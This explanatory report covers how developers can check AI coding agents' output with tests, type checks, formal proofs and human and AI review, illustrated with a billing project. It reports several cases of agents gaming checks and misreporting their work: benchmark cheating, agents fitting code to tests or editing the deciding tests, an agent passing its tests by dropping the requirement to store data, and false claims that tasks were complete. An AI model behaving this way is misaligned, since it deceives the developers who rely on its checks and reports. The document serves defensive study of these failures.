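Agents produce working code far more often than they did in 2025, but the security of that code has improved more slowly. The April 2026 figures here come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which applies SusVibes to new agents. In September, Endor Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest scores so far for both working code and security, with nearly twice the security score of its predecessor, Fable 5.

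| Agent | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, 2025 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Endor Labs tightened its scoring after finding the cheating in June. The trend is still clear, but on features where people had once made a security mistake, more than half of the best agent's working solutions were still insecure.

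Agents may also be following instructions better. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.4% of the failures in the Reddit posts in January 2025 to 20.7% in June 2026. Over the same period, a growing share of complaints were about agents that got stuck, wasted resources or stopped early. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people now trust agents with longer tasks, which give them more chances to fail in these ways. Because these are shares of all complaints, a rise in one kind lowers the shares of the others, so the real improvement could be smaller than it looks.

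The evidence on needless code is mixed. Snorkel AI runs a benchmark of how code quality declines as agents work on a program. At very high effort, GPT-6 Astra's code was less verbose than GPT-5.6 Sol's, with a score of 0.158 against 0.376. Astra also duplicated less code, and the two solved about the same share of the tasks. At medium effort, however, Astra's score for code bloat was 0.701, which was worse than its 0.559 at very high effort and almost identical to Claude Opus 5.5's score. A developer who chooses a cheaper, lower-effort setting for a routine task may therefore get more code to read.

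There is less evidence about the other mistakes. Lee and colleagues studied pull requests from 2025 agents, and nobody seems to have repeated the count of `any` with current agents. False claims of completion were still common in the survey by Wu and colleagues, which ran in August and September 2026.

Better models don't make the remaining faults easier to find. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) put the cost of each secure solution from Fable 5.1 at about $10, 47% less than with Opus 5. But Haynes estimated that the same run created about $7,800 worth of human review, because a reviewer has to read every solution to find the secure ones. Endor Labs sells security tools and so has an interest in this argument, but the problem also applies to the billing project. Agent B's endpoints have only the tests that agent B wrote, whereas the benchmark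 has hidden security tests that can later show which solutions are secure.

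## What can tests, type checkers and other automatic checks establish?

Some automatic checks can settle a narrow question almost completely, such as whether new type annotations changed what a module does. But no check can establish that a change is what the developer wanted, because that would require a complete and correct description of what they wanted, and nobody has one for the invoice endpoints. So the developer has to combine several checks and know what each one misses.

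| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The code is well formed and the computer can build it | Whether it does the right thing |
| Type checking | Values fit the declared types wherever the checker looks | Whether the types match real data, and whether a value of the right type is the right value |
| Existing tests | Behaviour that somebody once thought to test still works | New behaviour, and old behaviour that nobody tested |
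| New tests | The code gives the expected results on chosen examples | Other inputs, and whether the expected results are right |
| Property-based tests | A general rule held for hundreds of generated inputs | Inputs the tool didn't generate, and rules nobody wrote down |
| Mutation testing | The tests fail when somebody damages the code on purpose | Requirements that the code leaves out altogether |
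| Comparison of old and new behaviour | Both versions gave the same results on the inputs tried | Whether the old behaviour was right |
| Security scanning | The scanner found no known dangerous pattern | Faults that depend on the program's own rules |

An ordinary test of the invoice list might create three invoices and check that all three come back. A property-based test instead states a rule, for instance that going through all the pages yields every invoice exactly once. A tool such as Hypothesis, for Python, then generates lists that might break the rule: an empty one, one with 51 invoices, one in which many invoices have the same date. If the endpoint sorts only by date, invoices with the same date may change order between requests, and one of them can be left out of the results.

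In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing "more than 50" with "at least 50", and reruns the tests after each one. If the tests still pass, they would have missed that mistake. This evaluates the tests, not the code. It wouldn't reveal that agent B forgot to check who owns an invoice, because the code has no ownership check for the tool to change.

Comparing the code's behaviour before and after a change works well for tasks that should leave that behaviour the same. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes, which could stop other code from working, in 3.45% of 23,333 patches (proposed code changes) by agents and 7.40% of 36,991 by people. The agents may have had easier work, but 11.3% of their pull requests contained at least one such change.

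Security scanners look for patterns that are dangerous in almost any program, such as a password written into the code. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Unlike a crash, which is a fault in any program, showing an invoice to a stranger is a fault only if invoices are meant to be private.

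### Checking the type annotations

Agent A's task has an unusually strong check, because annotations aren't supposed to change what the program does.

Suppose first that the module were in TypeScript. The compiler removes the type annotations when it converts TypeScript to JavaScript, so `function price(seats: number): number { return seats * 49; }` becomes `function price(seats) { return seats * 49; }`. The developer can therefore compile the whole project with the same settings before and after the agent's work and compare the results. If the JavaScript is identical, the program that runs is unchanged. A test suite can't establish this because it covers only some inputs.

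Pohle's automatic comparison stops working when better types require real changes to the code, such as handling a missing value. For that stage, Pohle's plan is to use regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works, or to check by hand.

Some TypeScript features look like types but produce code. An `enum`, a named list of allowed values such as the company's plans, becomes an object in the running program. A decorator is a marker attached to a class or function. With one compiler setting, the compiler writes the types of decorated code into the JavaScript so that frameworks can read them. If an agent adds or changes an enum or decorator, the compiled output will differ and the developer will have to find out why.

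Python has no compilation step that removes annotations, so the developer needs a short script:

1. Parse both versions of `customers.py` into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code without its spacing and comments.
2. Delete the annotations from both trees, so that `seats: int = 0` becomes `seats = 0`.
3. Ignore new imports that only the annotations use.
4. Compare the trees and print any difference.

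The script would find the change to how agent A counts suspended seats, even among 140 lines of annotations. But it can't detect useless annotations, so the developer should also count the escapes, the constructs that switch off part of the type checker, before and after.

| What agent A writes | Syntax trees | Number of escapes |
|---|---|---|
| `seats: Any` | Same | Rises |
| `cast(int, seats)` | Different, but harmless | Rises |
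| `# type: ignore` | Same | Rises |
| `seats: Union[int, str, float, None]` | Same | Unchanged, unless the count includes wide unions |
| `if plan is None: return 0` | Different, and harmful | Unchanged |

The Python comparison has a weakness that the TypeScript one lacks, because some Python libraries read annotations while the program runs. Pydantic, for example, uses them to check and convert incoming data, and Python's own dataclasses use them to decide which fields a record has. With such a library, two versions can behave differently even if they have the same tree after the script removes the annotations.

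This would matter in the billing project if the customer details use Pydantic. The script would have reported no difference when agent A narrowed the type of the tax number, even though that change gave private customers an error page. For classes that such a library reads, the developer should keep the annotations in the comparison and look at every change. Loading a copy of the company's real customer records would also be a good test.

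Even if all these checks pass, an annotation can be false. The type checker may accept `seats: int` even though the import script passes the text "12", because the script has no annotations. A tool such as Typeguard can compare annotations with the actual values while the test suite runs, but it will find this mismatch only if a test runs the import script.

### Checking the three endpoints

The endpoints are new, so there is no old behaviour to compare them with. The developer can start from a written description of the interface, usually in a format called OpenAPI, which lists each endpoint's address, the fields it accepts, their limits and the possible replies. A tool such as Schemathesis reads this document and generates valid and invalid requests. It might send a negative amount, put a million characters in the description field, or leave out the customer. It checks that the program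 refuses bad requests, replies in the promised format and doesn't fail with an internal error.

The check can only catch behavior that contradicts the description. Some web frameworks, including FastAPI, can generate the description from the code. If agent B's code doesn't forbid negative amounts, the generated description will allow them too, and the test will pass. So the developer should write the limits down before agent B starts, or at least read the generated description.

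Generated requests also don't settle who may read which invoice. For that, the developer can list every role and every action and test each combination. Here is what agent B's specification implies for an account that has received invoice 5012:

| Who sends the request | Create an invoice | Fetch invoice 5012 | List the account's invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing staff | allowed | allowed | allowed |
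| The account's owner | refused | allowed | allowed |
| Another member of the account | refused | not found | not found |
| The owner of a different account | refused | not found | not found |
| Someone who hasn't logged in | refused | refused | refused |

That makes 15 tests, which a short loop can run. Agent B's specification required only one request per endpoint from someone without permission. A request from a visitor who hasn't logged in would meet that requirement, and the faulty `get_invoice` function would pass because it checks the login but not the owner. In the full table, it fails the tests for other members of the account and for owners of different accounts.

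Writing the table also exposes a gap in the specification. Agent B is supposed to reply "not found" to people without permission, but that reply makes little sense when an owner tries to create an invoice, because the invoice doesn't exist yet. The developer has to choose a reply for that case.

The tests should check the database as well as the replies, to confirm that a refused attempt to create an invoice didn't add one. They should replace `calculate_invoice` with a stand-in that returns at least two different amounts, so that an endpoint that always returns $49 fails. Once the billing function exists, the tests should also include the one that catches the mix-up of cents and dollars.

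### How much a pass should raise confidence

Suppose 80 of every 100 results from an agent are correct. The tests pass all 80, but they also pass a quarter of the 20 wrong ones, which is five. Of the 85 results that pass, 80 are correct, so a pass raises the developer's confidence from 80% to 94%. In general:

confidence after a pass = correct results that pass ÷ all results that pass

Now suppose the agent has fitted its work to the tests, by reward hacking or just by editing it until the tests passed, and 80% of the wrong results pass.

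| Out of 100 results | Ordinary case | Work fitted to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and pass | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong, but pass | 5 | 16 |
| All passes | 85 | 96 |
| Share of passes that are correct | 94% | 83% |

In the second case, the tests have told the developer almost nothing, although more results pass.

A pass is also weaker evidence on a hard task than on an easy one. If the agent gets only half of its results right, passing the ordinary tests raises confidence from 50% to 80%. A second check that catches three quarters of the remaining wrong results would raise the 94% to about 98%, but it must catch mistakes that the first one misses, so running agent B's own tests twice adds nothing.

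Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. The benchmark uses the tests that the projects' developers wrote for the original fixes. The researchers added tests for lines that the old tests never ran. They also had a model write plausible but wrong fixes that passed, and then write tests to reject them. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, the stronger tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%.

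The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under stronger tests. If those tests are correct, 37.8% of the agent's results were wrong, and the original tests had passed 44% of the wrong ones. Passing the original tests therefore raised the chance that a result was correct from 62% to 79%.

In one of the issues, Django had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five patches passed without converting the password. They would fail if the password were a number. Tests of the `add_seats` function could miss the same kind of mistake if they used only one kind of value.

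### Who should write the deciding tests

If agent B misunderstands who may read an invoice, it will probably build the same misunderstanding into its tests, so the tests will pass even though the code is wrong. The agent also decides when to stop by running checks it chose. In one task that Lyu and colleagues used, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent rebuilding a database tool stopped when its program passed only 47% of the hidden tests. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88%, so this problem may be shrinking, but agent B has no original program to compare its endpoints with.

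*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents' tests distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. Agents wrote tests for 619 issues, and the researchers ran those tests on 82,579 patches, which the benchmarks' official tests had already classified as correct or incorrect.

| Agent's model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Issues with no mistake at all |
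|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

In the earlier example, 80 of 100 results are correct. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, about 42 of the 100 would pass, and 40 of those would be correct, so a result that passes is about 95% likely to be correct. But 40 of the 58 that don't pass would also be correct. A developer who told an agent to keep editing until those tests passed would often be asking it to change correct code to satisfy a faulty test.

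The rates are probably pessimistic for simple tasks, because Lu and colleagues removed issues that most agents found easy. Some of the disagreements also came from vague requirements. In one issue about network addresses, an agent's test required an error for an empty setting, although neither the issue nor the official tests did. The agent's test also ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests checked but the issue didn't mention.

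Tests can also omit a requirement so obvious that nobody thought to write it down. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and still passed the tests.

The developer should therefore write the deciding tests before agent B starts, or have a separate session write them from the specification without seeing agent B's code. For the endpoints, most of these tests can come directly from the table of roles and actions. If an agent writes the tests, the developer still has to read them, which is usually quicker than reading the code. Agent B can write any number of other tests to guide its own work.

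A pass may also show only that agent B changed the deciding tests, if it can edit them. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in a benchmark by taking only the parts that an agent was supposed to write, putting them in a fresh copy of the project, and running the checks there. A developer can do much the same by having a server run the deciding tests from the main version of the repository against agent B's branch. The type checker's settings need the same protection, since changing one line can stop it from reporting a whole category of errors. Keeping a few tests where the agent can't read them also makes it harder for the agent to tailor its code to the tests.

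### Passing tests and acceptable code

Even good tests leave out much of what makes code worth merging. The evaluation group METR had maintainers of three well-known Python projects review agents' fixes for real issues. All the fixes had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, according to *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

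METR had four maintainers review 296 pull requests by agents and, to measure how strict the maintainers were, 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from agents. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each agent's approval rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the agents' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than their pass rates on the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was about 35 points.

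The maintainers said they rejected patches mainly because the code was poor quality (for example, verbose or in a style that didn't match the project), broke unrelated code, or didn't fix the issue. Better tests might have caught only the last two problems.

The agents METR tested used models that are all more than a year old, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The agents also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, so METR's figures are evidence about first submissions and don't show that agents can't produce acceptable code. In the billing project, the developer sent back agent A's first diff and accepted the second. METR was lenient in one way, because it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

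Working code can also fail a test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 tasks on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and experienced engineers marked 34.1%. Some tests rejected working code because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passed. The engineers judged this low coverage to be the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

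People working on real projects wrote each of these tests to check a particular change, and most companies' tests are written for the same reason. If agent B fails an old test, the developer should find out what the test was meant to protect before telling the agent to make it pass.

### Where formal proof is practical

A formal proof covers all inputs, while a test tries only some. The developer states a property in a precise mathematical language, someone writes a proof that the program has it, and a program such as Lean checks every step. The benchmark by Ye and colleagues includes a small banking project with the property that, in any ledger, creating an account with any unused number gives that account a balance of zero.

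Proofs about software used to take experts years, but AI has greatly reduced the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 functions that projects already used for fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. They show only that, in a mathematical model of the computer, the program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes.

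That is a strong guarantee for a library that reads files from strangers. It would do little for the endpoints, because a program can send an invoice to the wrong customer without crashing. To rule out that mistake by proof, somebody has to state who may read what and prove that the code follows that rule.

Agents can write some of these proofs too. Ye and colleagues gave agents 43 projects in Lean, with the required properties already written, and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. With 90 minutes per project, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 27. It proved 87.3% of the properties, but the code may have a real bug where a property is unproved. Newer models would probably complete more projects.

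In a few cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to prove correct. This counted as a success because the properties didn't cover speed. The properties can also be wrong. While the benchmark was being built, formal checks exposed several errors that careful human reviewers had missed.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes two gaps that a proof checker can't close. The first is between the code and the model of it. If one agent reads another agent's Python and writes a version in Lean, the proof is about the Lean version, which may leave out an error that the Python can raise. The paper cites a benchmark in which AI-written models of real systems scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code.

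The other gap is between the property being checked and what people want. In one example from the paper, a model had to translate into a formal statement the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model added the condition that x is a whole number, without flagging it. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

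Software outside the proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified compression program revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run.

For the type task, a proof would add little, because comparing the two syntax trees already answers the main question. For the endpoints, testing all 15 combinations of role and action is much less work than proving a rule about a whole web framework. The best candidate for a proof in this project is the code the developer is writing by hand. The rules for what a customer owes are fairly small and don't depend on a network or a database, and a mistake costs money.

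Eisele (2026) tried something similar in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, using Lean, TLA+ (a language for modelling how systems behave) and ordinary tests to enforce one rule in an inventory system. Such a rule might be that stock never becomes negative. In billing, it might be that nobody who changes plans twice in a month pays for the same day twice.

The developer could have an agent write the billing rules in Lean and prove that property. Customers would still be using the Python version, so the developer would need to run both versions on thousands of generated plan changes and compare the amounts. Tolmach and Klaus recommend such comparisons as a low-effort way to find some translation mistakes, though they don't prove that the two versions always behave the same way. For most companies, the property-based tests alone would probably be enough.

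## How well do human and AI reviewers catch what the checks miss?

Human and AI reviewers catch some of the faults that pass automatic checks, but they miss many. In a November 2026 experiment, AI reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes they saw. No good figure exists for the share of faults that people catch in AI-written code. It therefore matters which parts of a change the developer reads most carefully.

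### What is left to review

Once the checks pass, a reviewer still has to judge whether the change is what people need, whether it fits the rest of the program, and what it leaves out. Agent B's invoice list might follow the specification exactly even though the billing staff wanted unpaid invoices first. The pagination function Agent B added works, but it doesn't belong in a project that already has one.

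Omissions, such as agent B's missing ownership check, are the hardest to find because a diff shows only what somebody wrote, so the reviewer has to decide what the code should contain before reading it.

Review also serves purposes that tests cannot. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists spreading knowledge, training newcomers and keeping a team aware of changes.

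Developers say they are stricter with agents' work than with people's. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about both. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said reasoning through the critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. If some doubt remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one. These are questionnaire answers, and people may behave differently when they have several diffs to review.

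### How developers review in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The developers oversaw agents by setting limits in advance, planning the task with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched, probably because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. They talked most about review and described four shortcuts that made it manageable.

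| Shortcut | How it could fail in the billing project |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan instead of its code | The plan includes an ownership check, but the code doesn't |
| Treat passing tests as a guarantee | Agent B's tests repeat its misunderstanding of who may read an invoice |
| Skim the code and the agent's summary | `get_invoice` is two lines long and looks complete |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | A developer new to the web framework doesn't know what it leaves unprotected |

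One developer released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the answers agreed. A third avoided such shortcuts, and read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know how the code worked.

The developers also found agents' code slow to read because they hadn't written it. After each correction they felt they had to read all of it again, in case the agent had changed something else. Git can show just what changed between versions, which should remove most of that rereading.

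### How many changes nobody reviews

Figures for unreviewed changes vary widely, partly because researchers define a review differently. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from the AIDev collection. It found no recorded review on 61.4%, only AI reviews on 22.7%, and visible human participation on 15.9%. But this count misses maintainers who read a change and merge it without comment. In projects where the researchers could compare agent and human pull requests, people visibly took part in about 30% of the agent ones and 31% of the human ones.

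In those projects, however, 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. An agent's pull request with many human comments may therefore have been reviewed less closely than it seems.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for pull requests written by humans. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports a much higher share for May and June 2026, 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests.

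Much of the gap may come from whether each source counts the person who started the agent as a reviewer. Amplifying counts only reviewers other than the pull request's author. In the data from Agarwal and colleagues, the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The billing developer, who writes the specification, reads the diff and merges it alone, might count as a reviewer in only one of the studies.

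### How descriptions affect reviewers

Clear pull request descriptions seem to speed up decisions but don't necessarily improve them. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions that five agents wrote for their pull requests. Codex used the most headings and lists. Maintainers merged 82.6% of its pull requests, the highest share, and took a median of 0.02 hours, or just over a minute, to merge or close them.

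A minute is too short to review much code, but some developers may have read the change in Codex before opening the pull request, and Codex's changes were smaller than average. The researchers warn that simpler changes or better code could explain the quick decisions just as well as the descriptions do.

Reviewers seem to notice some misleading descriptions. The study of mismatched descriptions that Duma and colleagues cite also found that maintainers accepted pull requests with such descriptions less often and took longer to merge them. Still, if agent B writes that "all endpoints check permissions", the developer may see `require_login` and stop looking. It is safer to read the diff first and then compare it with the description.

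### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of using one's own judgement. Complacency is the tendency to check a system less closely because it usually works. Psychologists studied both in aviation and similar work long before coding agents existed.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people supervised an automated system while doing other tasks. Those whose system was consistently reliable missed far more of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. The problem largely disappeared when monitoring was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, and that practice and instructions don't reliably prevent them.

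A developer who delegates in parallel has to check a system that is usually right while other work also needs attention. The developer would probably review better in a separate block of time than in short breaks from working on the billing rules.

People who review agents' code show signs of complacency. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months.

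The researchers favour habituation as the explanation because the number of comments also fell. But the agents were updated that year, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The study didn't measure how many faults the reviewers missed, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Experiments on human reviewers

In an experiment reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling a revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect.

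This result seems to conflict with the survey by Rahman and colleagues, in which most people said they demand more evidence from AI. Perhaps they demand it for whole pull requests but not for small suggestions they can accept with one click. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment with 28 students, in which those who knew the code came from an AI model put more effort into checking some aspects of it.

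None of this evidence shows how often reviewers catch ordinary faults in agents' code. Even experienced reviewers disagree about what is acceptable, as METR found when maintainers rejected human patches that their projects had already merged.

Long diffs have been a problem since well before AI. A 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, published by the review-tool company SmartBear, is the usual source for the advice to read no more than 400 lines at a time and 500 an hour. That is about eight lines a minute, much slower than the 20 to 40 that Long and colleagues cite. At 500 lines an hour, agent A's 140 lines of annotations would take about 17 minutes.

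Maintainers today are also less likely to merge agents' larger changes. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that this holds after accounting for which agent wrote the change and whether anyone reviewed it. Adding tests made no significant difference to whether a change was merged.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

An AI reviewer is a model that reads a code change and reports problems, usually before a person looks at it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review the same 90 agent-written patches for Django. The models could read the project and run code, and their effort setting controlled how much work they did before answering. All 90 patches had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong when judged by stronger tests and the researchers' own corrections.

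| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

At medium effort, Haiku rejected 20% of the correct patches, the most of any setting.

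About 17 of every 100 Django patches that pass the tests in this benchmark are wrong. Out of 100 changes with that error rate, Opus at high effort would reject about nine of the wrong ones and five of the correct ones. About two in three rejections would be right, so a rejection is worth investigating. An acceptance would raise the chance that a change is correct only from 83% to 91%.

The true performance may be better, because the stronger tests may demand too much and some of the acceptances may have been reasonable. Opus judged that the issue clearly called for the tested behaviour in only six of the 55 wrong patches, and did not in 32. Shen's company also makes software that puts every change through an AI reviewer, although the results do not favour it.

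What a reviewer catches also depends on whether it knows the rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI review on bugs that break a field's conventions, such as dividing an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days when the convention is to count the actual days. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how well a reader could infer the rule from the code. Similarly, an AI reviewer can't be expected to find a mistake in the developer's rules for a change of plan on the 12th unless somebody gives it the company's rules in writing.

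AI reviewers also produce a lot of comments that don't help. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 45.2% of agents' pull requests that had only AI reviews, compared with 68.4% of those with only human reviews. In 60% of the 98 rejected requests the researchers examined, at most 30% of the AI comments counted as useful. The merge rates don't show that human review improved the code, since people may choose to review the more promising changes.

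### Whether a second model helps

When a session checks its own work, the assumptions behind that work are still in the model's input. A fresh session removes the earlier conversation, but the model still has the same tendencies. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on 30 pieces of AI-written work, a third of them code, with 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the same model scored slightly better than the original session, but the difference was not significant.

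Combining reviewers made more difference. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original one.

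A weaker match can even do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review and rewrite solutions to 116 programming problems without running any code.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. A developer can avoid this damage by having the reviewer report problems instead of editing the code.

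Adding reviewers helps less when they make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each accepted 45% of wrong changes, about 20% would get past both if their mistakes were independent (0.45 × 0.45), but 45% would if the second always agreed with the first. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews, Opus gave the same verdict every time, so running it again would have added nothing. Different models also make some of the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

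In the billing project, agent B might see that any member of an account can view its subscription and assume the same applies to invoices. An AI reviewer that reads the same files could easily make the same assumption. The table of roles and actions would help more than another model, because it records a decision that the code doesn't.

### What companies do

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

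In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. This group must overlap with the 47%, so that figure doesn't mean nearly half of companies have abandoned human review. The quality of the reviews is less clear, since 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

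Companies also give reviewers little help in deciding where to look. Of the respondents, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach customers, and a company that doesn't track them can't tell whether its reviews work. CodeRabbit has an interest in these findings, but they are plausible, and separate studies have found that review takes longer where firms use more AI.

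### Reviewing by consequence

A developer with limited attention should spend it first where a missed fault would do the most damage. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payment logic, permissions, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote them. Most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit go out without human review. In the billing project, this suggests the following order:

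1. **Permissions and data.** Before opening agent B's diff, the developer writes down who may use each endpoint, then finds the line that enforces each rule. They check what a request can write to the database and look through the session's log for commands that touched anything outside the branch. In agent A's diff, they read every line that the syntax-tree comparison flagged as a possible change in behaviour.
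2. **Altered tests.** The developer looks for deleted tests, skipped tests, changed expected results and looser type-checker settings. These come second because they determine how much the passing checks are worth.
3. **Routine annotations.** The developer reads a random sample of the remaining annotations and compares each one with the way the rest of the program calls the function.

The first two steps are worth most of the developer's time, even though they may cover only 100 lines. An AI reviewer can read everything in the meantime, and the developer can look into whatever it rejects.

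### What a sample of 60 can establish

Suppose agent A has gone on to annotate the whole project, adding 2,000 annotations. The developer picks 60 at random, checks them carefully and finds no fault. If 5% of all the annotations were wrong, each pick would have a 95% chance of being right, and the chance of 60 correct picks in a row would be:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%

If 5% or more of the annotations were faulty, a sample of 60 would contain at least one fault over 95% of the time. The developer found none, and so can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 5%. The rule of three, a shortcut for samples with no faults, divides three by the sample size and gives nearly the same limit (3 ÷ 60 = 5%). Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 annotations with no faults. One fault among the 60 would have raised the limit to about 7.7%.

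The calculation assumes that the developer recognises every fault they see. If they notice only half, the limit roughly doubles to 10%. The developer also has to pick each annotation separately from across the project. Sixty annotations from three files would be weak evidence about the other files, because an agent often repeats a mistake within a file. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, found no errors in 178 claims made by an AI review system, but declined to use the rule of three to limit the system's true error rate because the claims weren't independent.

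Even a valid limit of 5% allows nearly 100 wrong annotations. That may be acceptable if each one only slightly misleads the next reader, but sampling is a poor way to find a rare, severe fault. If one edit among the 2,000 makes customers with a missing plan pay nothing, a sample of 60 has only a 3% chance of including it. The syntax-tree comparison would flag that edit every time. Agent B's diff has only three endpoints, and any of them could expose every customer's invoices, so the developer should read all three.

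## Does delegation save time once supervision is counted?

Delegating a bounded task probably saves time when the agent usually gets it right and the developer can check the result quickly. When the result is slow to check or often wrong, delegation can take longer than doing the task by hand. Nobody seems to have measured how much time a developer saves by delegating one task while writing other code, so any estimate has to rely on a calculation and on studies of related questions.

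### The cost of one delegated task

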